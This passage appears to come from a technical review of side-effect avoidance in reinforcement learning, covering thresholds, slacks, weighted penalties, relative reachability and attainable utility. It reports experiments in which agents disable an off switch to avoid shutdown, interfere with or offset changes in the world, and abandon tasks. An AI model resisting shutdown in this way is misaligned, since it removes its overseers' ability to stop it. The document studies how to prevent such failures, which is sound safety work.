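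In room A, the quick route earns 45 and the 15-step route earns 35. Never finishing earns about −1000 but harms nothing. The table below lists the option the rule ranks highest under each of the eight settings, followed by the results of the ten trained agents. The second column and the harm counts are calculated from the rules and the average rewards.

| Thresholds (task, table, cat) | Option the rule favors | Average task reward | Agents that displaced the table | Agents that disturbed the cat |
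|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 0, 0 | 15-step route | 37.2 | 8 | 4 |
| 35, 0, −50 | 15-step route | 37.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 35, −50, 0 | Quick route | 43.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 35, −50, −50 | Quick route | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| −1000, 0, 0 | Never finishing | −718.5 | 0 | 3 |
| −1000, 0, −50 | 15-step route | −718.5 | 0 | 3 |
| −1000, −50, 0 | Quick route | −75.2 | 10 | 0 |
| −1000, −50, −50 | Quick route | 30 | 10 | 0 |

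When all three thresholds are at their higher values, never finishing fails the task threshold and the two routes tie at 35. The table breaks the tie in favor of the 15-step route. When the task threshold is switched off, never finishing is the only option that meets both impact thresholds.

The rule favors the 15-step route in three settings, but no agent learned that route in either room. Harland and colleagues attribute this to agents rarely exploring far from a route once they have found one that is good enough. The detour in Sokoban caused the same difficulty. When the table had priority and the task did not, the agents usually protected the table by repeating a useless action until the episode ended. Tercan and Prabhu also list failure to reach the goal among the practical problems of earlier thresholded methods.

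The training schedule may have made this worse. Each agent cycled through the eight settings during 4,000 episodes, apparently with one set of Q-tables. The eight settings lead to different later choices, so a Q-value learned under one can mislead the agent under another. The convergence proofs in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* allow any number of ranked objectives but assume a fixed ranking.

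### From complaint to new thresholds

After training, the researchers froze the Q-tables and turned exploration off. The agent then followed a cycle that Harland and colleagues call Act-Assess-Apologise:

1. The agent acts and checks whether the person has become upset.
2. If so, it looks for a harm that is present and that began recently, and blames itself for that harm.
3. It apologizes with a fixed template that acknowledges the harm, names the cause and promises to give that objective priority.
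4. It changes its thresholds to match the promise.

A complaint about the table, for example, raises the table threshold to 0. The results suggest that the agent also switches off the task threshold. While the task threshold stayed at 35, protecting the table had little effect (first two rows above), but after complaints about the table, most agents in room A stopped finishing the task. The agent keeps any priority it has already apologized for. If a new complaint concerns one of these, it says that it cannot improve further. It apologizes at most once per episode.

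The experiment used four types of simulated people, who cared about only the table, only the cat, both, or neither. The agent always knew whether the person was upset, and nothing outside the experiment ever upset anyone. A real robot would have to infer this from faces or voices, and would sometimes mistake unrelated distress for a complaint about its actions.

### How well the agent adjusted

Harland and colleagues ran each of the ten trained agents from each of the eight settings, for 80 runs per room and type of person. Each run had ten episodes without apologies, ten with them and ten more without. The last three columns below compare the first ten episodes with the last ten. These columns and the percentages of correct causes are calculated from the published changes and the agents' average rewards before any apology.

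| Room, and what the person minds | Apologies | Correct cause | Table spared | Cat spared | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, table | 345 | 93% | 30% → 81% | 83% → 69% | 81% → 38% |
| A, cat | 86 | 23% | 30% → 30% | 83% → 90% | 81% → 79% |
| A, both | 345 | 44% | 30% → 90% | 83% → 69% | 81% → 35% |
| B, table | 12 | 92% | 85% → 100% | 14% → 0% | 99% → 100% |
| B, cat | 78 | 99% | 85% → 1% | 14% → 99% | 99% → 90% |
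| B, both | 800 | 99% | 85% → 100% | 14% → 0% | 99% → 100% |

The paper gives averages of 9% for the cat in room A and 24% for the table in room B, because it counts settings in which nobody complained as 0% correct.

The clearest success was in room B with a person who minded the cat. In six of the eight settings, ten runs produced exactly ten apologies, so one complaint per run was enough. After that, the cat was safe in almost every run, though the robot displaced the table instead, which this person did not mind.

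The share of finished tasks does not show how slow the robot became. In room B, with only the cat protected, the average task reward was −184, compared with 47 for the quick route. If one run in ten never finished, as the published changes imply, the other nine averaged about 140 steps, when 15 would have been enough. Harland and colleagues scored the task only as satisfied or unsatisfied, so their comparison of behavior before and after apologies does not include this delay.

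In room A, when the person minded only the table, the robot protected it but in most runs no longer did its job. Harland and colleagues argue that giving up the task is desirable when that is the only way to avoid a serious harm. This fits the case where the person minded both harms, since no route avoids both. But the person who minded only the table would have been happy with the 15-step route, and the robot gave up the task because it had never learned that route.

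The agent was worst at finding the cause of a complaint when the person in room A objected to the cat being disturbed. The robot can displace the table and disturb the cat within a few steps of each other, so both harms are recent when the person gets upset. In the two settings with the task threshold at 35 and the table protected, one more run in ten spared the cat after complaints about it, while two more spared the table, so the agent sometimes corrected the wrong behavior. Over all the settings, the cat was safe in six more runs out of 80. The paper reports this gain as statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the 80 runs come from only ten trained agents, so they are not independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

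Harland and colleagues propose that the agent ask the person whether it has understood the complaint. It could also learn from the absence of complaints. If it moved the table yesterday and nobody complained, the table is less likely to be the cause of today's complaint.

The agent could identify the cause of a complaint correctly and still repeat the harm. In room B, the person who minded both harms received 800 apologies, one in every episode of every run. The agent named the right cause 99% of the time, but after apologizing for running over the cat's tail, it ran over it again in the next episode. It had learned no way to spare both the table and the cat, and its fixed order put the table first. In the one setting where the agents had been sparing the cat, a complaint about the table made all ten of them start disturbing the cat.

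The order of the two impacts therefore matters as much as their thresholds, and complaints do not change that order. Nothing in the paper suggests that Harland and colleagues meant the table to matter more than the cat. A designer could instead give priority to the harm that the robot can't repair, so that a person who minds both would have to put up with a displaced table but the cat would be left undisturbed.

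AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) also describes an agent with a separate objective for each social, legal or ethical norm, along with a proof that an optimal agent minimizes violations when the norms do not conflict. The living room experiment covers the harder case where norms conflict.

### What a complaint can and cannot teach

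The experiment shows that a person's reactions can replace some of the designer's choices. The designer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether a household cares more about its table or its cat, and the agent needs no retraining when a different person moves in. However, the agent doesn't learn how much harm a person will accept, because it only switches each threshold between two preset values, the ends of the reward range. The designer still has to know that range but doesn't have to tune a threshold within it. Such intermediate thresholds proved fragile when the rewards changed size.

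A person can also object to behavior that the impact reward does not count as harm. In room A, with the task threshold off and only the table protected, all ten agents ended their episodes with the table in place before any apology. Yet in that setting the person who minded the table received 30 apologies. Some agents probably moved the table and put it back, which upsets someone who sees it happen even though the potential-based reward cancels out. The agents could not adjust to these complaints because the table threshold was already at its strictest.

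The larger limitation is that the agent adjusts only after it has harmed somebody. In room B, the robot usually had to run over the cat's tail once in each run before it changed its behavior. Waiting for a complaint is reasonable when the robot has displaced a table, since it can put the table back, but not when it has broken an heirloom that can't be replaced.

A cautious designer could start with every impact protected and loosen the limits after complaints. This would require the person to complain about unfinished work. The simulation includes a complaint about episodes longer than 50 steps, but none of the four types of person made it. So when the robot in room A stopped collecting the rubbish, nobody complained and nothing prompted it to start again.

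People can also state their preferences before any harm occurs. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer both the order of the objectives and the tolerance on each from choices between pairs of options. In their model, the probability that a person sees option x as significantly better than option y on objective i is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_i [r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i]))

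Here r_i is the reward on that objective, α_i measures how consistently the person judges, and ε_i is the tolerance. The probability passes one half only when the difference in reward exceeds ε_i. If neither option is significantly better, the next objective decides. Fitting the model to many choices gives the rewards, their order and the tolerances together. The examples come from cancer treatment and organ transplants, where learning from mistakes would be unacceptable. But the method can learn only about outcomes that people are asked to compare, whereas a complaint can draw attention to an outcome that no one thought to include, if the agent has an objective for it.

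### Later work on the apology agent

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) develop the idea further in *Adaptive Alignment*, as a proposal without a new test of the agent. They describe a robot that starts with a default policy, treats facial expressions and tone of voice as feedback, and stores a profile for each person. It could move between neighboring policies in small steps rather than switch abruptly, though large changes would then take longer. They acknowledge that the agent can correct misaligned behavior only after it has occurred, and that the correction may not make up for the harm. They therefore want to combine the approach with methods that predict preferences in advance.

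More kinds of harm would also make the approach harder to train. Two settings for each of three objectives give eight combinations, while ten would give 1,024. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most studies use two to four. They also cite the apology agent as an example of a system that people can steer without retraining.

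*AI Apology*, a review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024; published in a journal in December 2025), points out that the 2023 agent met only simulated users and could get stuck repeating that it was unable to do better. It is therefore unclear whether people would accept its apologies. In the human studies they reviewed, people reacted badly to systems that promised to improve and then did not, and no form of apology, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a system that kept making mistakes. Those studies mostly used robots that were scripted or secretly controlled by a person, so they cannot show how people would respond to an agent that really changes its behavior. The research continued as a doctoral project co-funded by CSIRO, the Australian national research agency, whose own *AI Apology* describes a plan to build the apology component on hierarchical multi-objective reinforcement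 learning.

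## Putting the task first: side-effect avoidance within a slack

The apology agent compared its options on the task first, but its designers fixed in advance how much task reward was enough. A slack instead sets the limit relative to the best the agent could do. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) gave a slack to agents that don't initially know which of their actions do harm. Such an agent finds the best plan for its task, then picks the plan with the smallest side-effect penalty among those that are at most a set amount worse at the task. It plans with a model of where each action leads and how it affects task performance, so it doesn't need trial and error to learn the task. The model leaves out side effects, so the agent has to learn about them.

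In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) put the task first because they have in mind owners who care more about the task than about the side effects. If avoiding a rug made a robot take ten times as long to push a box, the owner might prefer some dirt on the rug. A weighted sum of the two objectives is hard to tune and may not guarantee how well the agent does its task. Some other methods they review forbid the agent to change certain things, and one of these shuts the agent down if it can't finish without a side effect.

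Their method covers only harms that are undesirable but not dangerous, that follow certain actions immediately and every time, and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task.

### Spending the slack

Suppose a robot has to push a box across a room with a rug in the middle. The quickest route takes 100 units of time and the slack is 15, so the robot may use any route that takes 115 units or less.

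| Route | Task cost | Side-effect penalty | Smallest slack that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Over one corner | 108 | 10 | 8 |
| Along the fringe | 114 | 8 | 14 |
| All the way round | 125 | 0 | 25 |

The robot goes along the fringe, which takes 6 more units of time than crossing the corner and saves only 2 units of penalty. It does this because, within the slack, it uses task cost only to break ties. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, an agent uses a slack of half the optimal task value when a quarter would have left a penalty of only three units, a trade that many owners would not want.

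They also give a way to calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The planner finds the best plan, removes every harmful action from the model and plans again. The slack is the difference in cost between the two plans, here 125 − 100 = 25. The user has to choose a slack if no plan is left, which means the side effects are unavoidable, or if the calculated slack is more than they would accept.

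### From whole plans to single actions

An agent chooses one action at a time, so it has to turn a limit on the whole plan into a limit on each action. Allowing the full slack at every step can fail badly. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 points, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the slack is 1. Two steps from the goal, moving forward has a value of 9 and waiting has a value of 8.1. Waiting is within the slack, and stays within it at every step, because the estimate always assumes that the agent will move on afterwards. If a harmful tile lies between the agent and the goal, the agent waits forever.

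Tercan and Prabhu found a similar failure with thresholds, in a maze where reaching the goal ranked above avoiding bad tiles. If the threshold equals the reward at the goal, only the last step meets it, because discounting lowers the value of every earlier step. The agent then heads for the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent never has to reach it. Tercan and Prabhu replaced Q-learning with a method that adjusts the agent's policy directly. In the maze, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time.

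Saisubramanian and colleagues use a rule from Wray and colleagues that shrinks the slack δ to a smaller tolerance η for each action:

η = (1 − γ) δ

In the example, η is 0.1 and waiting loses 0.9, so the agent may not wait. Even if the agent loses η at every step, its total discounted loss cannot exceed the slack, because η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ. This prevents the problem described earlier, in which many small losses are each allowed but together exceed the limit.

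However, the rule is very cautious. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 15, the tolerance is 0.75 per action. If the route along the fringe branches off at a single point, turning onto it loses 14 points at once, so the rule forbids the turn unless the slack is at least 280. With γ = 1, the tolerance is zero. Tercan and Prabhu note that slacks small enough to preserve the convergence proof are generally too tight to express what users want, and that looser slacks may still work in practice.

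### Learning what counts as harm

The agent starts with no penalty for side effects and learns one from feedback, whereas agents that penalize change in general need no human judgement. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent asks about random actions in random states and receives the exact penalty | People can rarely give exact penalties |
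| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action the agent asks about | The agent can't tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severely harmful actions | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | A person watches the agent, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | The person has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | The agent compares a person's route with its own plan and treats every difference as harm | The agent learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |
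| Exploration | The agent tries random actions and receives the penalty | Mistakes may be dangerous outside a simulator |

Approval, corrections and demonstrations don't provide a number, so the agent records zero for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty for any other. This sometimes exaggerates the harm. After a correction, the agent penalizes every action except the one the person named, although several others may have been acceptable.

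The agent then trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty for actions that nobody has judged. In the driving test below, the model's only inputs are whether the car is going fast, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is near. These give at most eight combinations, so feedback about one splash applies to every similar puddle on the map.

This works only if the agent's description of the world includes whatever causes the harm. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's data, leaving only whether it was pushing a box, feedback helped much less. Every stretch of floor then had the same predicted penalty, so the penalty could not steer the robot around the rug.

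### What the tests found

The tests used two simulated worlds of 15 by 15 cells, with five layouts each. In one, a robot pushed a box to a goal, with a task penalty of 1 per action and a side-effect penalty of 10 on some surfaces and 5 on others. In the other, a car received a task penalty of 1 for a fast move and 2 for a slow one. Driving fast through a puddle carried a side-effect penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. The human feedback apparently came from a program that was always right, and Saisubramanian and colleagues leave mistaken feedback to future work.

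Corrections reduced side effects with the fewest samples, because the person directly identified harmful actions on the agent's route. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well, and demonstrations didn't always help, even with more samples. Exploration worked about equally well whether the agent tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. It mostly covered the area around the agent's usual route, where the agent needs the information.

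When the robot could not reach the goal without some harm, strict approval did worse because the robot had to choose the milder harm but could not tell which one it was. An agent that subtracted a weighted penalty did poorly with learned penalties but sometimes came close to the best possible result with the true penalties. The researchers had to adapt that agent to their setting, so the comparison is rough.

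To test the effect of slack, they varied it from 40% to 100% of the amount they calculated for avoiding all harm. The side-effect penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the task cost rose only slightly. The calculated slack was typically at most 15% of the task cost, so avoiding side effects in these worlds added little to that cost.

The per-action formula does not fit this result well. Slowing down for a puddle adds one unit of cost, so at γ = 0.95 the car would need a slack of 20 to slow down. A direct drive across the grid takes at most 28 fast moves, so a 15% slack is at most about 4. The formula would still let the car steer around a puddle on a route of equal cost, but that requires no slack. Since the penalty fell as the slack grew, the planner probably applied the slack more loosely than the formula requires.

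*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) later applied Q-learning to simulated warehouse robots in neighbouring rooms, which make too much noise if they push boxes over certain surfaces at the same time. Each robot learned its own task, discarded the actions that lost too much task value, and coordinated with its neighbours to choose among the rest. With six robots, this removed about 60% of the side effects while the robots kept at least 90% of their original task value.

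The robots used little of their slack. In a comparison across team sizes, six robots used 2.6% of it on average. Seven robots in larger rooms used 36% and removed 90% of the side effects. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the low use to the cautious per-action rule. The stated slack is therefore an upper limit and may be a poor guide to how much time the agent will give up.

A person can also prevent side effects by changing the robot's surroundings. In a second set of tests, Saisubramanian and colleagues let a simulated helper choose among 24 changes to the box-pushing room, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After seeing at most five of the robot's routes, the helper found a change that prevented the side effects with no slack. In the driving world, where the car had to slow down or take a longer route, preventing side effects required a slack of 25%.

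### Which objective should come first

A task-first agent that compared whole plans would have done well in the four gridworlds of the 2021 study. The careful plan loses 2 points of task reward in Doors and about 6 in Sokoban and BreakableBottles, so a slack of 7 would be enough for all three. In UnbreakableBottles, the fast plan needs no slack. The per-action formula would allow no slack in any of these worlds, because γ was 1.

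TLO^A's threshold stopped working when the impact reward shrank. The slack is just as fragile, but it depends on the size of the task reward. If a designer multiplies the task reward by 10, a slack of 7 no longer covers even the two extra steps for closing the doors. Multiplying the impact reward changes nothing, because the agent only uses it to rank the plans within the slack.

The two orders also fail differently when the routes that do less harm are much worse for the task. Suppose a larger rug leaves the robot with three routes, which have task costs of 100, 112 and 300 and impact penalties of 60, 40 and 8. With a slack of 15, the task-first robot takes the second route, despite its penalty of 40. With an impact threshold of −8, the impact-first robot takes the third. If the third route were blocked, the impact-first robot would stay where it was, much as TLO^A stalled while holding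 two bottles, and the task-first robot would still take the second route.

A designer can translate a slack into an impact threshold for one known environment. In the original room, a task-first agent with a slack of 15 takes the route along the fringe, which has a penalty of 8. An agent with an impact threshold of −8 takes the same route, because it has the highest task return of the routes that do at most 8 units of damage. For any list of complete plans, the designer can likewise find the plan that the task-first agent selects and use its impact as the threshold. No plan with a higher task return can meet that threshold, because it would also have been within the slack and the task-first agent would have preferred it.

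According to *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017), Pineda and colleagues showed how to rewrite a planning problem with limits on some objectives as a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. But the designer has to solve the problem first to find the threshold that matches a given slack, and that threshold is wrong as soon as the room changes. With the larger rug, the threshold that matches a slack of 15 is −40. The choice between a slack, which limits the lost time, and a threshold, which limits the damage, therefore matters most for an agent that will work in places its designer has not seen.

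Owners of household machines may well prefer to limit the time lost to avoiding side effects. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports a survey with 183 valid responses about each of two machines, a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes sharply. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible, and most would accept a slower job, such as a longer drive, to avoid them. This supports the idea of a slack for minor harms, but it is weaker evidence for how large the slack should be, because the delays were hypothetical.

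If a machine could injure someone, avoiding side effects should come before the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that their ordering may have to change in this way when side effects are safety-critical. With the task first, an agent that can't avoid an injury within a slack of 15 units of cost will cause one.

Many machines can cause both serious and minor harm. A delivery robot, for example, can knock over a child or scuff a floor. If its designer has to put all side effects in one objective, the robot will be either too cautious about floors or not cautious enough about children. With three objectives, the designer could rank a threshold on injuries first, the task with a slack second, and scuffed floors last. The robot would then stop rather than risk hitting a child, but it would not abandon a delivery to avoid scuffing the floor.

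## Weighted impact penalties in gridworlds

The main alternative to a threshold or a slack is the weighted sum, which can use any measure of impact as its penalty:

total reward = task reward − w × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and w is the weight. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why they prefer a weighted penalty to a ban on irreversible changes. A ban would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much someone wanted the omelette. With a suitable weight, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but the small gain from a shortcut through a vase does not.

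### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The first is the starting state, which TLO^A uses. The inaction baseline, which Leike and colleagues also discuss, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

As with the resident's chair, using the starting state as the baseline causes problems when something other than the agent changes the world. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. This baseline penalizes the agent for that irreversible change, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

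The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it creates an incentive that Leike and colleagues warned about, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In the Vase gridworld, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt.

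The stepwise baseline penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But it can miss delayed harm. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. This can be fixed by simulating two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and comparing the results.

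Even then, the baseline works well only if doing nothing is defined well. If a car's agent does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction for a newer side-effect penalty, because this baseline penalizes each effect once and does not penalize inaction.

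### Relative reachability

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This measure gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, because the agent cannot return in either case. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

The sum runs over every state x in the state set S, which contains |S| states. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach, so it also penalizes changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

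Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the starting state. After breaking one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. After breaking both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4, or 0.75.

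By the same count, each additional broken vase in a larger room adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. Three broken vases give a penalty of 0.875 and ten give 0.999, so the first vase adds more than all the others together. The penalty therefore does little to deter an agent that has already broken a few vases, though it still grows with the damage.

The researchers tested the measures with tabular Q-learning over 10,000 episodes and 20 repetitions. The table shows what agents with discounted relative reachability learned. In the Box gridworld, the agent has to move a box out of its way, as in the side-effects level of Leike and colleagues.

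| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase | Keeps the box out of the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Keeps the box out of the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Keeps the box out of the corner |

For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, so a poor choice of weight does not explain the failures. In Sushi, the agent reaches the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish, so even a tiny weight makes it interfere. In Vase, once the agent has its 50 points, only the penalty influences it.

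The inaction baseline worked in Vase when the measure was undiscounted and counted only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty and had nothing to offset. The simpler measure, whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed in Box under all three baselines. Pushing the box to the side leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the agent cannot return to the exact starting state whichever way it pushes the box. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more than pushing it to the side, because the corner rules out many more states. The impact reward in Sokoban does not make this distinction.

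The exact calculation does not scale because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. Even the bottle gridworlds, with 240 states, have 57,600 pairs. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect simulator to work out what inaction would have led to.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals unrelated to the task, and the agent learns a table of Q-values for each. The penalty for an action a in state s compares it with doing nothing, written ∅:

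penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

total reward = task reward − w × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Q_i is the Q-value for the i-th auxiliary reward. The scale is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the penalty. Relative reachability is a special case in which each auxiliary goal is to reach a particular state, and only losses count.

The idea is that breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder, probably including the one the designer intended, so the auxiliary rewards can be crude. Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such reward functions were enough to prevent the side effects they tested.

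The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off has almost no ability to achieve anything, so disabling the off switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents disabled an off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted changes in both directions. However, a penalty on gains also discourages improvements that people would want.

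Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, with a task reward of 1 and a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. An agent with the full method, a perfect model of the world and nine steps of lookahead did as well as possible in all five. Changing one design choice at a time produced the expected failures. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was moving towards a person, and with the inaction baseline it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the off switch.

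A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives one point for every step the agent stays on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the agent has two steps to act. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the Q-value assumes the agent will disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of about 250. Thresholds and slacks fail in the same way when the agent applies them one step at a time.

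With small weights, the agent pushed the box into the corner, and with any weight w above 1 it never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, so the total reward for finishing is 1 − w. The limit of 1 depends on the size of the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the goal were worth 50 points, the limit would be 50.

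### The weight in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game on a large grid whose cells live, die or spread depending on their neighbors. The game has billions of states, and the agent can disturb a pattern by walking past it. In the "append" tasks the agent creates gray cells in marked areas, and in the "prune" task it removes red ones. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells, which do not affect the task reward, end up from where they would have been without the agent.

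Random rewards over so many states would be too hard to learn, so the researchers used one auxiliary reward. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained with the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
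|---|---|---|
| Append, still patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Prune, still patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same |
| Append, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Append, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, which counts the cells that differ from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility in the second and third tasks, but also less reward. In the last task, where cells change by themselves, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, so the starting-state baseline failed there as it had in Sushi.

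The useful range of weights was narrow. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the agent with the default final weight of 0.1 earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. In the main comparison it caused only 28% as many, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and as the weight increased towards the highest setting of 5, it stopped moving. The penalty also does not prevent damage while the agent is still learning.

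### The weight as an exchange rate

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), explains in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* why agents go from inaction to recklessness as the penalty weight w falls. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes utility − impact/allowance, where the allowance is 1/w. When the allowance is tiny, the agent picks the highest-utility plan among those with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. When it is huge, the agent picks the highest-utility plan regardless of impact. In between, it switches to a higher-impact plan once the allowance exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

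In the plant example, these changes come at the two limits on the sensible weight, 31 and 0.5:

| Change of plan | Extra impact | Extra task value | Allowance needed | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From waiting to shifting the plant | 2 | 62 | 0.032 | 31 |
| From shifting to breaking the pot | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The robot gains 31 task points per unit of impact when it starts shifting the plant, but only half a point per unit when it starts breaking the pot. TurnTrout proves that this ratio always falls, because the agent first takes the actions that gain the most task points per unit of impact.

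TurnTrout suggests starting with a small allowance and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the first catastrophic plan needs a much larger allowance than the first useful one. In the example, the designer could double the allowance five times after the robot starts shifting the plant, and the pot would still be safe. The gap between the two allowances is a ratio, so the starting value matters too. An allowance of 1 has no meaning by itself, so he suggests starting with one as small as the impact of making one paperclip.

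TurnTrout also gives a condition under which reasonable plans become available well before catastrophic ones become optimal. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Then a catastrophic plan cannot become the best choice until the impact allowance is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the level at which a reasonable plan is available. Donald Hobson objected in a comment on the post that a plan with enormous impact might have even more enormous utility, and he preferred a fixed limit on impact. TurnTrout replied that bounded utility rules this out.

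The objection is stronger when nobody can bound the task reward. If breaking the pot opens the way to a second room and is worth 200 points, the robot breaks it once the allowance reaches 8/158, or about 0.05. The gap between the allowances for shifting and breaking the pot then shrinks from a factor of 62 to a factor of 1.6. Loosening an impact threshold instead would allow shifting at −2 and breaking at −10 in both cases, a factor of 5. The weight leaves more room for error than the threshold with the original task values, but less with the second room.

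A limit on impact can also select plans that no weight selects, as in the case where shifting the plant scratched the floor. The route along the fringe of the rug is another such plan, but a weighted robot loses little by not taking it, because the robot crosses only one corner of the rug at weights between 0.4 and 1.7 and goes all the way round the rug at weights above 1.7.

### Measuring impact and combining it with the task

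A designer has to decide how to measure impact and, separately, how to combine that measure with the task reward. The baseline and relative reachability are part of the measurement, while the weight, threshold and slack are ways of combining it with the reward. Researchers often introduce a measure and a weight together, which makes it easy to blame one for a failure of the other.

A lexicographic agent inherits every flaw of its impact measure, and strict priority can make the consequences worse. Suppose TLO^A used a starting-state baseline in the Sushi gridworld, and taking the dish off the belt required a ten-step detour. A weighted agent would stop interfering once the weighted penalty for an eaten dish fell below ten points. With a threshold too strict to accept an eaten dish, TLO^A would take the detour however long it was. A looser threshold would let the dish go by, but it would also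 let the agent do an equal amount of damage itself. The four gridworlds of the 2021 study could not reveal this problem because nothing in them moves by itself.

An existing impact measure can be kept when the rule for combining it with task reward changes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks a version of the attainable utility penalty above task reward, and below deference to people, access to the off switch and truthfulness. He enforces this ranking with large gaps between the weights, and his guarantees are mathematical proofs. Because the agent is uncertain about the state of the world, the penalty compares the agent's expectations before and after the action.

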